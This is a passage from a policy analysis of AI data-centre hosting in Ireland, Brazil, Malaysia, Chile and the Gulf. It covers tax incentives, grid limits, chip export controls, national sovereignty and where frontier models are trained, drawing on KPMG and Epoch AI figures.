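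KPMG's classification suggests that most of the €104 billion would probably still exist if the large data centres had opened elsewhere in Europe, although losing every data centre overnight would cause enormous disruption. It lists two types that need to be in Ireland because they run services such as payments and emergency systems. These are buildings where many tenants rent small spaces and companies' own private centres, and together they have 97 MW of the 1,543 MW installed. Very large "hyperscale" sites have 88% of the capacity, and many of their customers could use a site in another EU country.

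KPMG also estimates that Ireland would lose €11 billion of value added and 94,000 jobs in 2030 if it restricted further building. The estimate covers the part of the economy that needs data centres nearby and is sensitive to delay, which was worth €89.2 billion in 2024 and would reach about €100.5 billion in 2030 if it grew 2% a year. KPMG counts all of that growth as lost, which assumes that hospitals, banks and shops would not grow at all for six years without more data centres. Yet it expects capacity to grow by 19% between 2025 and 2030 under existing contracts, faster than the 13% growth in output. A shortage would arise only if companies needed much more computing for each euro they produce. AI could cause that, but KPMG's calculation doesn't measure it.

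### Jobs, tax and investment per megawatt

The report's figures for construction and operation are more useful. In 2024 these activities supported €2.2 billion of value added, 19,500 jobs and €280 million in employment taxes, including the effects on suppliers and on shops where workers spend their wages. More than half the jobs were in construction, and KPMG expects those to fall to zero by 2030 if no new connections follow. Its assumptions per megawatt give the following for a 100 MW hyperscale site:

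| What a 100 MW site in Ireland brings | Amount |
|---|---|
| Construction cost | €1.1–1.3 billion |
| Construction work | about 5,500 full-time jobs, probably for a year each |
| Permanent jobs at the site | 180 |
| Running costs | €130–150 million a year |
| Local business rates | €6 million a year |

Smaller data centres employ 430 people per 100 MW. The assumptions imply about 3,200 permanent on-site jobs across the country. The sites' value added is about €0.7 billion a year, or more than €200,000 per worker. If the average salary were €100,000, wages would account for less than half of it. The rest would cover depreciation, local rates and profit, much of which goes to foreign owners.

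The state collects about €149 million a year in employment taxes from the operating data centres and, at €60,000 per megawatt, about €93 million in rates. Fearon estimates the extra cost to households at €715 million over nine years, an average of €79 million a year. The state would collect much of the employment tax anyway, because Ireland has low unemployment and most of these workers would pay tax in other jobs. Fearon's estimate leaves out what shops and factories paid, and the emergency generators cost another €1 billion. On this evidence, the net gain from the data centres alone is small and could be negative.

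The best economic argument for hosting data centres concerns corporation tax, which KPMG did not estimate. KPMG argues that technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland are less likely to leave if their data centres are there too. According to AlgorithmWatch, foreign multinationals paid 88% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2023, and ten companies paid 57% of that share. The total was about €24 billion, so those ten paid an average of about €1.2 billion each. Nobody has estimated how much refusing new data centres would raise the chance of one such company leaving, but if it were ten percentage points, the expected loss would be €120 million a year, more than all the rates data centres pay.

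### Redata and other incentives

Brazil's Law 15.504, which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed in September 2026, created a special tax regime for data centres called Redata. It replaced an emergency measure of 2025 that lapsed without a vote in Congress. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, the state suspends import tax, the tax on industrial products (IPI) and two social contributions (PIS and Cofins) on equipment for approved data centres, and the suspension can become permanent if the company meets the conditions.

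In return, a company must obtain all its electricity from renewable or low-emission sources, meet sustainability criteria and invest 2% of the value of its tax-free equipment in Brazil. It must also direct at least 10% of the computing it actually supplies to the domestic market, research institutions or public bodies. In the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the investment requirement can fall to 1.6% and the supply requirement to 8%. A company can avoid the supply requirement by spending another 10% of the equipment's value on research and development.

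A 100 MW site that buys servers worth US$3 billion would have to invest US$60 million in Brazil, plus US$300 million if it exports all its computing. The 10% requirement costs nothing to a cloud company that already sells to Brazilian customers, because the law does not require a discount. The original bill was stricter, requiring companies to reserve 10% of installed capacity for Brazilians and banning them from exporting or using that part when domestic demand was low, according to the text attached to *Nota Cetad/Coest nº 013* (2026), a cost estimate by Brazil's tax authority, Receita Federal.

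The bill also limited water use to 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 100 MW site would use about 120,000 litres a day, less than a hundredth of what Google planned to pump at Cerrillos. Like Google's redesign there, such a limit saves water but increases electricity use in hot weather.

The government estimated it would give up R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and about R$1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The 2026 figure is almost certainly far too high, because the law did not exist until September. The figure is close to a full year of losses at the R$0.44 billion a month estimated by Receita Federal, the tax authority. Receita Federal described its work as preliminary and relied on private market studies because it had no data on an AI computing market in Brazil.

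Relief from IPI, PIS and Cofins ends on 31 December 2026 because of Brazil's wider tax reform, while import tax relief lasts five years, the law firm Machado Meyer explained before the bill passed. By the tax authority's monthly figures, 82% of the benefit disappears at the end of 2026. In late November, companies still could not use the scheme because the government had not issued the rules. Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) reported that ministries disagreed over which energy sources should qualify and that the industry feared the scheme would lose its value. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026) reported the same day that the decree was waiting for Lula's decision on natural gas.

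Senators had widened the category of low-emission power by dropping a requirement to prove "reduced environmental impact", a change that favoured hydropower, according to one senator cited by BMA. A new gas plant could supply a data centre in the evening, when Brazil is short of capacity, but classifying it as low-emission would weaken the condition that justified the tax break. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports that critics already consider the environmental safeguards vague, especially for Indigenous, riverine and Quilombola communities (the last descend from people who escaped slavery).

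Malaysia gives up tax on profits instead. Since 2022, a digital infrastructure scheme has given companies a tax allowance equal to all their qualifying investment over up to ten years. They can use it to offset all their taxable income. Suppose a company invests RM5 billion in a data centre and earns RM500 million a year in taxable income. At the 24% corporate rate it would owe RM120 million a year, but the allowance cancels the bill for ten years. The annual saving is nearly twice the RM63 million that analysts expected the 2025 electricity tariff to cost a 100 MW site, so the government may return more to data centres through the tax scheme than it collects through the tariff.

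Chile's national data centre plan, which the science ministry presented in December 2024, mainly offers help with finding sites and getting permits. It gives up less revenue than a tax holiday. The environmental exemptions of January 2026 may be worth more to a developer than the plan, because they can avoid months of delay.

### Why the local share matters

Brazilian business groups argue that the investment justifies the cost. Their manifesto, *Uma decisão estratégica que o Brasil não pode mais adiar* (2026), promises investments of billions of reais and cites a United Nations finding that data centres accounted for a fifth of the value of new-site investment projects. But much of the spending on an AI data centre goes to imported servers, and the host country gains only from the value that stays there.

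In the worked price example, a data centre competes with households for 100 units of electricity, and the last unit is worth 80 to the households. The data centre's first unit is worth 140 in all, assuming electricity is its only cost. If half of that value stays in the country, the unit is worth 70 locally, less than the 80 a household gives up. The grid would still connect the data centre, because its owner bids on the whole 140, so the unit would go to a use worth less to the country.

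At least 57% of the first unit's value has to stay in the country to make up for what the household loses. For all ten units the data centre buys, the required share is 75%, because they are worth 1,200 in total and households lose use worth 900.

The electricity bill counts towards the local share. In the shortage, the data centre pays 1,000 of its 1,200 for power, so more than 75% stays in the country if local investors own the power plants. The share can be much lower if foreign investors own them or if the data centre gets a discount. The table shows how the shortage affects the whole country when the price rises from 80 to 100.

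| Case | Households | Local owners of power plants | Local gain from data centre's profit | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All profits stay | −1,900 | +2,000 | +200 | +300 |
| The data centre's profit leaves | −1,900 | +2,000 | 0 | +100 |
| That profit and half the plants' extra profit leave | −1,900 | +1,000 | 0 | −900 |
| The data centre's profit leaves, and it pays only 80 for its ten units | −1,900 | +1,800 | 0 | −100 |

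A discount of 20 per unit is therefore enough to turn a small national gain into a loss. Households lose the same amount in every row, so even when the country gains, they are no better off unless the government taxes the plants' owners and passes the money on to them.

The danger is smaller once the country can build new power plants. If the data centre pays the full 80 for each of its 15 units, households lose nothing and the project yields a surplus of 450. But if the owner is foreign, the country gains only what it can collect of that 450, mostly through tax. A government that waives the tax for ten years gives up most of that gain.

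### Who owns the site, the chips and the model

Governments also hope that hosting will bring control. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) noted that the Brazilian measure that preceded Redata listed "digital sovereignty" among its aims. In its open letter *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026), the technology industry association Brasscom argued that Redata strengthens Brazil's sovereignty over the infrastructure and data behind the new economy.

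A data centre has several layers, and a different party may control each one.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Whose law reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building and grid connection | The operator, often a foreign company | The host country's |
| Chips | A cloud company or a tenant | The host country's, and US export rules even after the sale |
| Model | The developer | The developer's home country's, and the host's while a copy is there |
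| Data | The customer and the cloud company | The host's, the customer's and often that of the cloud company's home country |

A host government has the most control over the physical data centre. It can refuse a permit, cut the power in a shortage or tax the building. It can also inspect or seize a server, but the data on it may be encrypted, and the developer can delete its model remotely.

The site at Pecém is an example of divided control. Its operator, Omnia, is Brazilian, but its customer, TikTok, has a Chinese parent, ByteDance. Brazil's data protection law applies there, Chinese law binds ByteDance, and US export rules apply to any advanced American chips inside.

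Ireland has a similar gap between location and control. KPMG counts data sovereignty as a benefit because companies can store sensitive data under Irish jurisdiction. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. KPMG's report also describes growing European interest in "sovereign cloud", which it defines as services governed by local law that protect sensitive work from foreign access. A foreign-owned data centre in Dublin meets only part of that definition.

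### American chip rules and Malaysia

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended controls to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Ireland was among 18 partners that could buy almost freely. Malaysia, Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria each faced a general limit until 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1.2 kW each, including cooling, that many chips would draw 60 MW, about 6% of the 1.05 GW that Malaysian data centres used in early 2026.

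Companies that met American security conditions could exceed the limit. A large US cloud company could apply to put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing in any one of these countries. Malaysia could therefore have expanded its computing capacity mainly through American companies, on terms set by the US government. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Malaysia had little influence over the decision to introduce the rule or the decision to rescind it.

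American officials still worried that chips were reaching China through Malaysia. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported in July that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transferring or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice.

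A permit controls chips that leave Malaysia, but not a Chinese company's use of them there. American rules generally require a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even for use in another country, but the same company can rent computing power from someone else. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes of data. They used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips to train a model, and planned to take the results home. If each server held eight chips, the cluster drew about 3 MW. ByteDance is a far larger customer and one of the most important tenants in Johor.

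In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons. Ordinary commercial training remained possible. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use of chips under export controls. That month the Commerce Department also began to consider, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 directly to China. Controls on remote use would drive Chinese tenants away from Malaysia, and direct sales might too, since those companies could compute at home. But the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, so Chinese companies would still have some reason to rent newer ones abroad.

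US decisions about who may use AI chips can affect Malaysian electricity bills. If a change in US law made Chinese tenants leave Johor, data centre operators would lose income, and other electricity customers could have to pay for idle capacity once the penalties and minimum payments ran out. Malaysia can check an operator's contracts with its tenants, but the US government has not promised that those tenants can keep using the chips.

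### China's draft controls

China has also proposed controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export approval, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It excludes access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

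The distinction between deployment and access matters to host countries. A Chinese company would need Beijing's approval to put a restricted model on servers in Johor, but not to keep the model on servers in China and let Malaysians use it through an app. The draft therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to serve foreign customers from home, which would reduce demand for power in Malaysia but leave no copy of the model there. A project that used American chips to run a restricted Chinese model could need permission from both Washington and Beijing, and Malaysia's approval would not replace either.

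### Leverage or dependence

Supporters of hosting think that a government gains bargaining power over companies once they have invested billions in its territory. The economist Raymond Vernon described this idea in 1971, with mines and oilfields in mind. Before a company invests, it has more bargaining power because it can go elsewhere. Afterwards it can't move the mine, and the government can raise its taxes.

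This applies only partly to data centres. A building and its fixed equipment cost roughly €12 million per megawatt in Ireland, and the company can't move them. AI servers cost more than twice as much, at US$30 million per megawatt, and last about five years. Every few years, the owner therefore has to decide whether to make most of the investment again in the same country. A government that imposes a harsh tax may collect it until the servers wear out and then find the building half empty. It can reduce that risk by making its terms predictable and requiring companies to commit for as long as the power plants last.

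Those who see dependence point to the public investment hosts make to attract private money. AlgorithmWatch reports that the academic Patrick Brodie traces Ireland's policy to a post-war decision to rely on American investment, which shaped its infrastructure as well as its taxes. A state that draws so much revenue from ten companies may hesitate to charge them more for electricity, even if it legally can. Export rules add a dependence that Vernon's mining countries did not have, because a foreign government can stop the supply of new chips.

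Much of the disagreement is about how easily companies would leave. Rosi Leonard, the data centre campaigner at Friends of the Earth Ireland, told AlgorithmWatch that companies are unlikely to abandon what they have built, even under stricter rules. If she is right, Ireland has more bargaining power than its ministers use. The evidence so far mostly supports her. Neither Dublin's closed grid nor Malaysia's higher tariff has ended companies' interest in building, though companies can express interest without committing to build.

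A host with spare power and a grid connection to offer can therefore ask for more than most governments have, especially before it signs. It could ask for computing as well as money. A tenth of a 100 MW site's power would run about 8,000 H100-class chips, a large resource for a country's universities and hospitals. Redata lets companies supply research institutions or public bodies, but it doesn't make the computing free, and companies can instead sell to ordinary Brazilian customers or pay for research projects. So Brazil could give up the tax and supply the power without gaining any publicly controlled computing.

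## How grid limits affect where frontier models are trained

What a host government can ask of a company depends on where else the company could build. Companies can move frontier model training more easily than almost any other computing, because it doesn't have to happen near users. If full grids and higher tariffs push AI investment from one country to another, the effect should appear first in where companies train these models.

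### What a training site needs

In a frontier training run, each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and every few seconds all the chips combine their results before the next step can start. Companies therefore put the chips on one campus and join them with very fast links, so they need all the power in one place.

S&P Global reports an estimate by EPRI, a research institute for the American electricity industry, that the largest training runs draw 100 to 150 MW each. EPRI expects the figure to double or triple every year, reaching 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. In August 2026, Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* still put the record at a little over 100 MW, but developers publish little about their newest models, so larger runs may be missing from the data.

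Companies can also split a training run between sites. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to *Power demands of frontier AI training* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Epoch AI thinks this may let runs grow beyond the power available at any one site. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel 500 km through fibre and back, a small delay when each training step lasts seconds. Moving enough data between campuses during each step is harder, so they need private, high-capacity lines. A country with 200 MW to spare could in principle host part of a larger run if it had such a line to the other sites.

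Companies can train a model on a different continent from its users, because the finished model is a file that can be sent anywhere. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under half an hour. In inference, when people use the trained model, every request has to travel to the data centre and back. A delay of a tenth of a second does not matter in a chat, but it adds ten seconds when an AI agent makes 100 requests one after another. Hospitals, banks and governments also often have to keep their data in their own country. Inference therefore tends to spread towards users, while companies can train wherever they get power soonest.

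A training site also needs a lot of money and the newest chips, because older chips use more power for the same work. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that projections for 2026 range from $600 billion to $700 billion. The site must also be secure, because anyone who copies the finished model file gets the result of the whole training run, and the buildings would be valuable targets in a war.

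### Why delay costs more than electricity

The AI developer Anthropic uses an Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power (the power its computers can draw, excluding cooling). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $39.3 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for other sites give almost the same rate, so the rate is a standard assumption, not a figure from Amazon's accounts.

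At that rate, a site with 1,000 MW of IT power costs $38 billion. Suppose the servers cost $30 billion and last five years, as in the surplus-power example, and the rest pays for buildings and equipment that last twenty.

| Yearly cost of a site with 1,000 MW of IT power | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Servers | 6.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 0.4 |
| Electricity at $60 per MWh, with 20% extra for cooling | 0.63 |

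Electricity is 9% of the site's total cost. A finished site without power costs about $530 million a month. Halving the price of power would save $315 million a year, or about $1.6 billion over the life of the servers, but a three-month delay in getting power would cost about as much.

This assumes that the company has already bought the chips. If it hasn't, it can postpone the spending and perhaps buy better chips later, but it loses customers and falls behind its competitors. That loss is harder to estimate, though companies' behaviour suggests they think it is large. Meta, for example, put part of its data centre in New Albany, Ohio, into tents and signed a ten-year contract for off-grid gas power. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that this halved the building time.

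### The largest AI sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 its dataset covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other equipment. On average such sites use 60% to 80% of their capacity. In September, when the dataset had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

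The table lists the five largest operating sites, Malaysia's largest site, and four large projects at an earlier stage. SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

| Site | Running (MW) | Planned total (MW) | Owner of the chips | Main user | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee, US | 1,246 | 1,531 in 2027 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | Its own gas plant in Mississippi |
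| New Carlisle, Indiana, US | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 | Amazon | Anthropic | Utility grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas, US | 824 | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI | Grid and on-site gas |
| Prometheus, Ohio, US | 676 | 1,022 in 2028 | Meta | Meta | Off-grid gas and the grid |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia, US | 636 | – | Microsoft | Microsoft | Utility grid |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | 473 | 473 | Unknown | Unknown | Utility grid |
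| Fairwater Wisconsin, US | 369 | 2,263 in 2028 | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Utility grid |
| Hyperion, Louisiana, US | 0 | 2,064 in 2029 | Meta | Meta | New gas plants |
| Stargate New Mexico, US | 0 | 1,750 in 2028 | Oracle | OpenAI | On-site gas |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 | 1,000 in 2028 | Probably G42 | OpenAI | Gas, nuclear and solar |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Nusajaya could have anywhere from about 340 to 660 MW. Companies also use these sites for many jobs at once, so a 1,000 MW site does not imply a 1,000 MW training run.

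Almost all the large sites are American, although Epoch AI includes smaller sites elsewhere to balance its coverage. Nusajaya, run by the Singapore company DayOne, ranked fifth in the world until Prometheus overtook it at the end of November.

### What the data centres in the four host countries do

No developer has publicly named a data centre in Ireland, Malaysia, Chile or Brazil as the place where it trained a frontier model. Developers seldom disclose where they train, so this doesn't prove that nobody has done it.

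Malaysia is the most likely exception. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the site holds Nvidia chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s, and the site's power is at least three times what EPRI estimates for the largest training runs. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, and ByteDance is a large tenant in the Malaysian state of Johor. Their best models are close to the frontier, but the report doesn't establish that any particular model was trained in Malaysia. Johor's data centres also do ordinary cloud computing, according to *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

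Ireland, Chile and Brazil mostly host ordinary cloud services, and most of Ireland's data-centre load predates the AI boom. Data centres around Santiago and São Paulo mainly serve local and national customers, and the site at Pecém is for TikTok, a video company. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario, assumes that all of Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power.

Grid size partly explains where frontier models are trained. A site with 1,000 MW of IT power draws about 1,200 MW with cooling. That is nearly a third of Ireland's average metered demand in 2025, roughly an eighth of Chile's average demand and about 6% of Malaysia's peak, but less than 2% of Brazil's average demand. Ireland would have to rebuild its power system to supply such a site, while Brazil could supply one if it had transmission lines and evening capacity in the right place. Epoch AI's *What you need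 to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 GW of AI data centres would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

### Gas turbines, chips and money

The grid limits AI sites in the United States too. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) reports that three buildings at the Louisiana campus were complete in September 2026 and most of the others were well advanced, but none were running. The local utility expects to finish two gas plants next to the campus, totalling 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI assumes that the buildings will open then. Meta may get some power earlier from the existing grid. If it waits to buy the chips, the delay will cost it much less than the calculation above implies.

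Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) reports that by late August, twelve tents at the northern end of the Prometheus site in Ohio looked finished but had no power. Six depended on a gas plant due in November. The other six may have to wait until July 2028 for another plant.

American companies have mostly responded to grid limits by generating their own power, and they have stayed in the country. Meta's two off-grid plants in Ohio can produce 400 MW, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. SpaceXAI built its own 1.2 GW gas plant, whereas Amazon at New Carlisle and Microsoft at Fairwater relied on the utility grid, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. SpaceXAI put its turbines just across the state line from Memphis, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI went from clearing land to 946 MW in under 16 months, while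 New Carlisle took 32 months to reach 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI was faster partly because it began next to an existing building.

At $530 million a month, a 16-month lead is worth about $8.5 billion. Even if generating power with its own turbines doubled the company's electricity cost, that sum would cover the extra cost for 13 years. People living nearby do not share in this gain. According to Cleanview, aerial photographs of SpaceXAI's first Memphis site showed up to 35 gas turbines, although the original permit was for 15.

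In Dublin, companies can't easily copy SpaceXAI's approach, because the grid can't take more generators and Irish policy opposes gas-powered sites without a grid connection. Malaysia may move closer to the American approach. In 2026, DayOne and TNB signed a non-binding agreement to explore up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation and batteries at a planned data centre in Selangor (Oladimeji, 2026, *DayOne, TNB Plan 1.5GW Onsite Power For Selangor Data Center*). The proposal has no financing yet.

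American chip export rules limit how much computing capacity a country can build, even if it has plenty of power. China generates more electricity than any other country, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chips, not electricity, limit that site, because China can't buy the best American ones and its own are weaker.

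State support that covers servers can outweigh the price of electricity. Each ten percentage points of tax on $30 billion of servers costs $3 billion, more than half-price power would save in nine years. Brazil's Redata scheme could therefore matter more in choosing a training site than the surplus wind in Ceará, but only if companies can use it before most of its benefits expire at the end of 2026.

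Local opposition has stopped American projects too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres and that residents have opposed a Michigan site for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres. A company that loses a site in one American town can look in another state with the same chip rules and legal system, so these refusals rarely push a project abroad.

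Money may become a tighter limit. In August 2026 an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more computing power. But Epoch AI had estimated in June that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or use savings. AI shares fell sharply in October and November as investors worried about financing and slower data centre construction. If borrowing becomes more expensive, the projects most at risk are probably those without chips, customers or power contracts, which includes much of what developers have announced in smaller host countries. No company has publicly tied a cancellation in the four countries to the fall in share prices.

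The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 also pushed up fuel prices. A modern gas plant needs about seven million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, so a price rise of $5 per MMBtu adds about $35 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a site with 1,000 MW of IT power, that is about $370 million a year, or three weeks of its capital costs. An Irish household that uses 3,682 kWh a year would pay about $130 more a year if gas set the price in every hour. A company could absorb the rise, but it would be a serious cost for many households, so expensive gas is more likely to change who can afford electricity than where companies train models.

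### The Gulf as a test

If abundant energy were enough to attract frontier training, the Gulf states should be the strongest competitors to the United States and China. They have gas, sunshine, money and governments that want the investment. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and American technology companies announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, which planned the Olkaria data centre with Microsoft, leads the project. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site for OpenAI.

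Nothing was running at the Stargate UAE site on 23 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). In December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that workers had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW. The site was only then starting commissioning, when engineers test the equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Building the first 200 MW took about 18 months, which is fast, but longer than SpaceXAI took to build its gas-powered site.

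The partners in Stargate UAE describe the site as a regional service centre rather than mainly a place to train models. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* lists low-latency inference, meaning quick answers to users, along with scientific discovery and uses in local industries. OpenAI could still train models there.

Chip supply could limit the project more than electricity does. Epoch AI cites reports that G42 or Oracle may buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE. Colossus 2's first 110,000 such chips needed about 239 MW, so one year's quota would roughly fill the first two buildings. At that rate, the other 800 MW would take nearly four more years to fill, although newer chips may draw more power each and American companies may have other allowances. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to the chips,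 according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The war then made the location riskier. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. A Reuters report in The Straits Times said that the UAE was likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country, and was considering air defences and underground buildings. Each smaller site would suit inference well, but a training run spread across all of them would need very fast links.

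G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, quoted a view from a technology forum that big companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. So far they haven't. Construction continued through the war, and preparations for the next phase have begun. Even the UAE's energy has limits. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Gulf case suggests that abundant energy can attract a large AI site, but that chips and security determine how large it becomes and what companies do there.

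### Projects that moved, and projects that stopped

Announcements are poor evidence that a project has moved, because a company can announce a site without paying for it. The table lists power in use, buildings that companies have paid for, and plans separately. Its figures mix IT power with grid capacity, so they show only the approximate scale.

| Project | Running | Built or under construction | Announced or reserved only |
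|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | – | – |
| DayOne in Selangor, Malaysia | 0 | 0 | Up to 1,500 MW of power supply |
| Data centres in Ireland | About 900 MW | – | 1,100 MW reserved; 6,000 MW of further interest |
| TikTok's site at Pecém, Brazil | 0 | 300 MW | – |
| Microsoft and G42 at Olkaria, Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1,000 MW |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 0 | 200 MW | 4,800 MW |

The best evidence that limits on new data centres move projects across a border comes from Singapore. Because its land and power are limited, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has approved only a few since 2022. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) reports that these restrictions slowed Singapore's growth, while Microsoft, ByteDance and Singapore's own Sea Group took space across the strait in Johor. DayOne is based in Singapore, but its first data centre there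 will have only 20 MW. Johor would have attracted some of this investment anyway because its land and power are cheaper. Still, Singapore's restrictions shifted part of the load to Johor's substations and part of the risk to TNB's customers.

Dublin's closed grid has stopped projects, but where they went is harder to show. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre at Grange Castle, partly because the grid lacked capacity. In 2025 Irish newspapers reported that Amazon had dropped plans for a €300 million Dublin factory to make racks for its servers, after delays in getting a grid connection. Data centres had helped to fill that grid, so one part of the industry may have crowded out another.

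Other cancellations had different causes. Google dropped its design for Cerrillos after a dispute over water, and the developer at Kota Damansara withdrew after residents objected. At Pecém the grid operator refused a connection and then granted it, and the project did not move.

Malaysia's tariff has had no comparable effect. Nearly nine-tenths of Nusajaya's capacity opened after the higher prices took effect in July 2025, though DayOne had planned much of it before then. Analysts expected data centres to pay 60 sen per kilowatt-hour, or $150 per MWh at about four ringgit to the dollar, which is two and a half times the $60 per MWh in the calculation above. At the Malaysian price, a site with 1,000 MW of IT power would pay about $950 million more a year, which is less than the cost of two months' delay.

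DayOne has stayed in Malaysia and adapted to its conditions. It signed contracts with TNB subsidiaries for about 1.5 GW of solar panels and 2.2 GWh of batteries, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne accelerates growth with US$4.5 billion raise*. If the panels average 16% of their full output, they will produce about half the electricity Nusajaya is likely to use in a year. The batteries could run the site for four or five hours, so it will still need TNB's power plants for most of the night.

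The 2025 tariff rise would cost Nusajaya about $100 million a year at full load, or about 12 days of its capital costs. No company has publicly cited the tariff as a reason for cancelling or moving a project. An increase would probably have to be several times larger to matter as much as a few months' delay in connecting to the grid.
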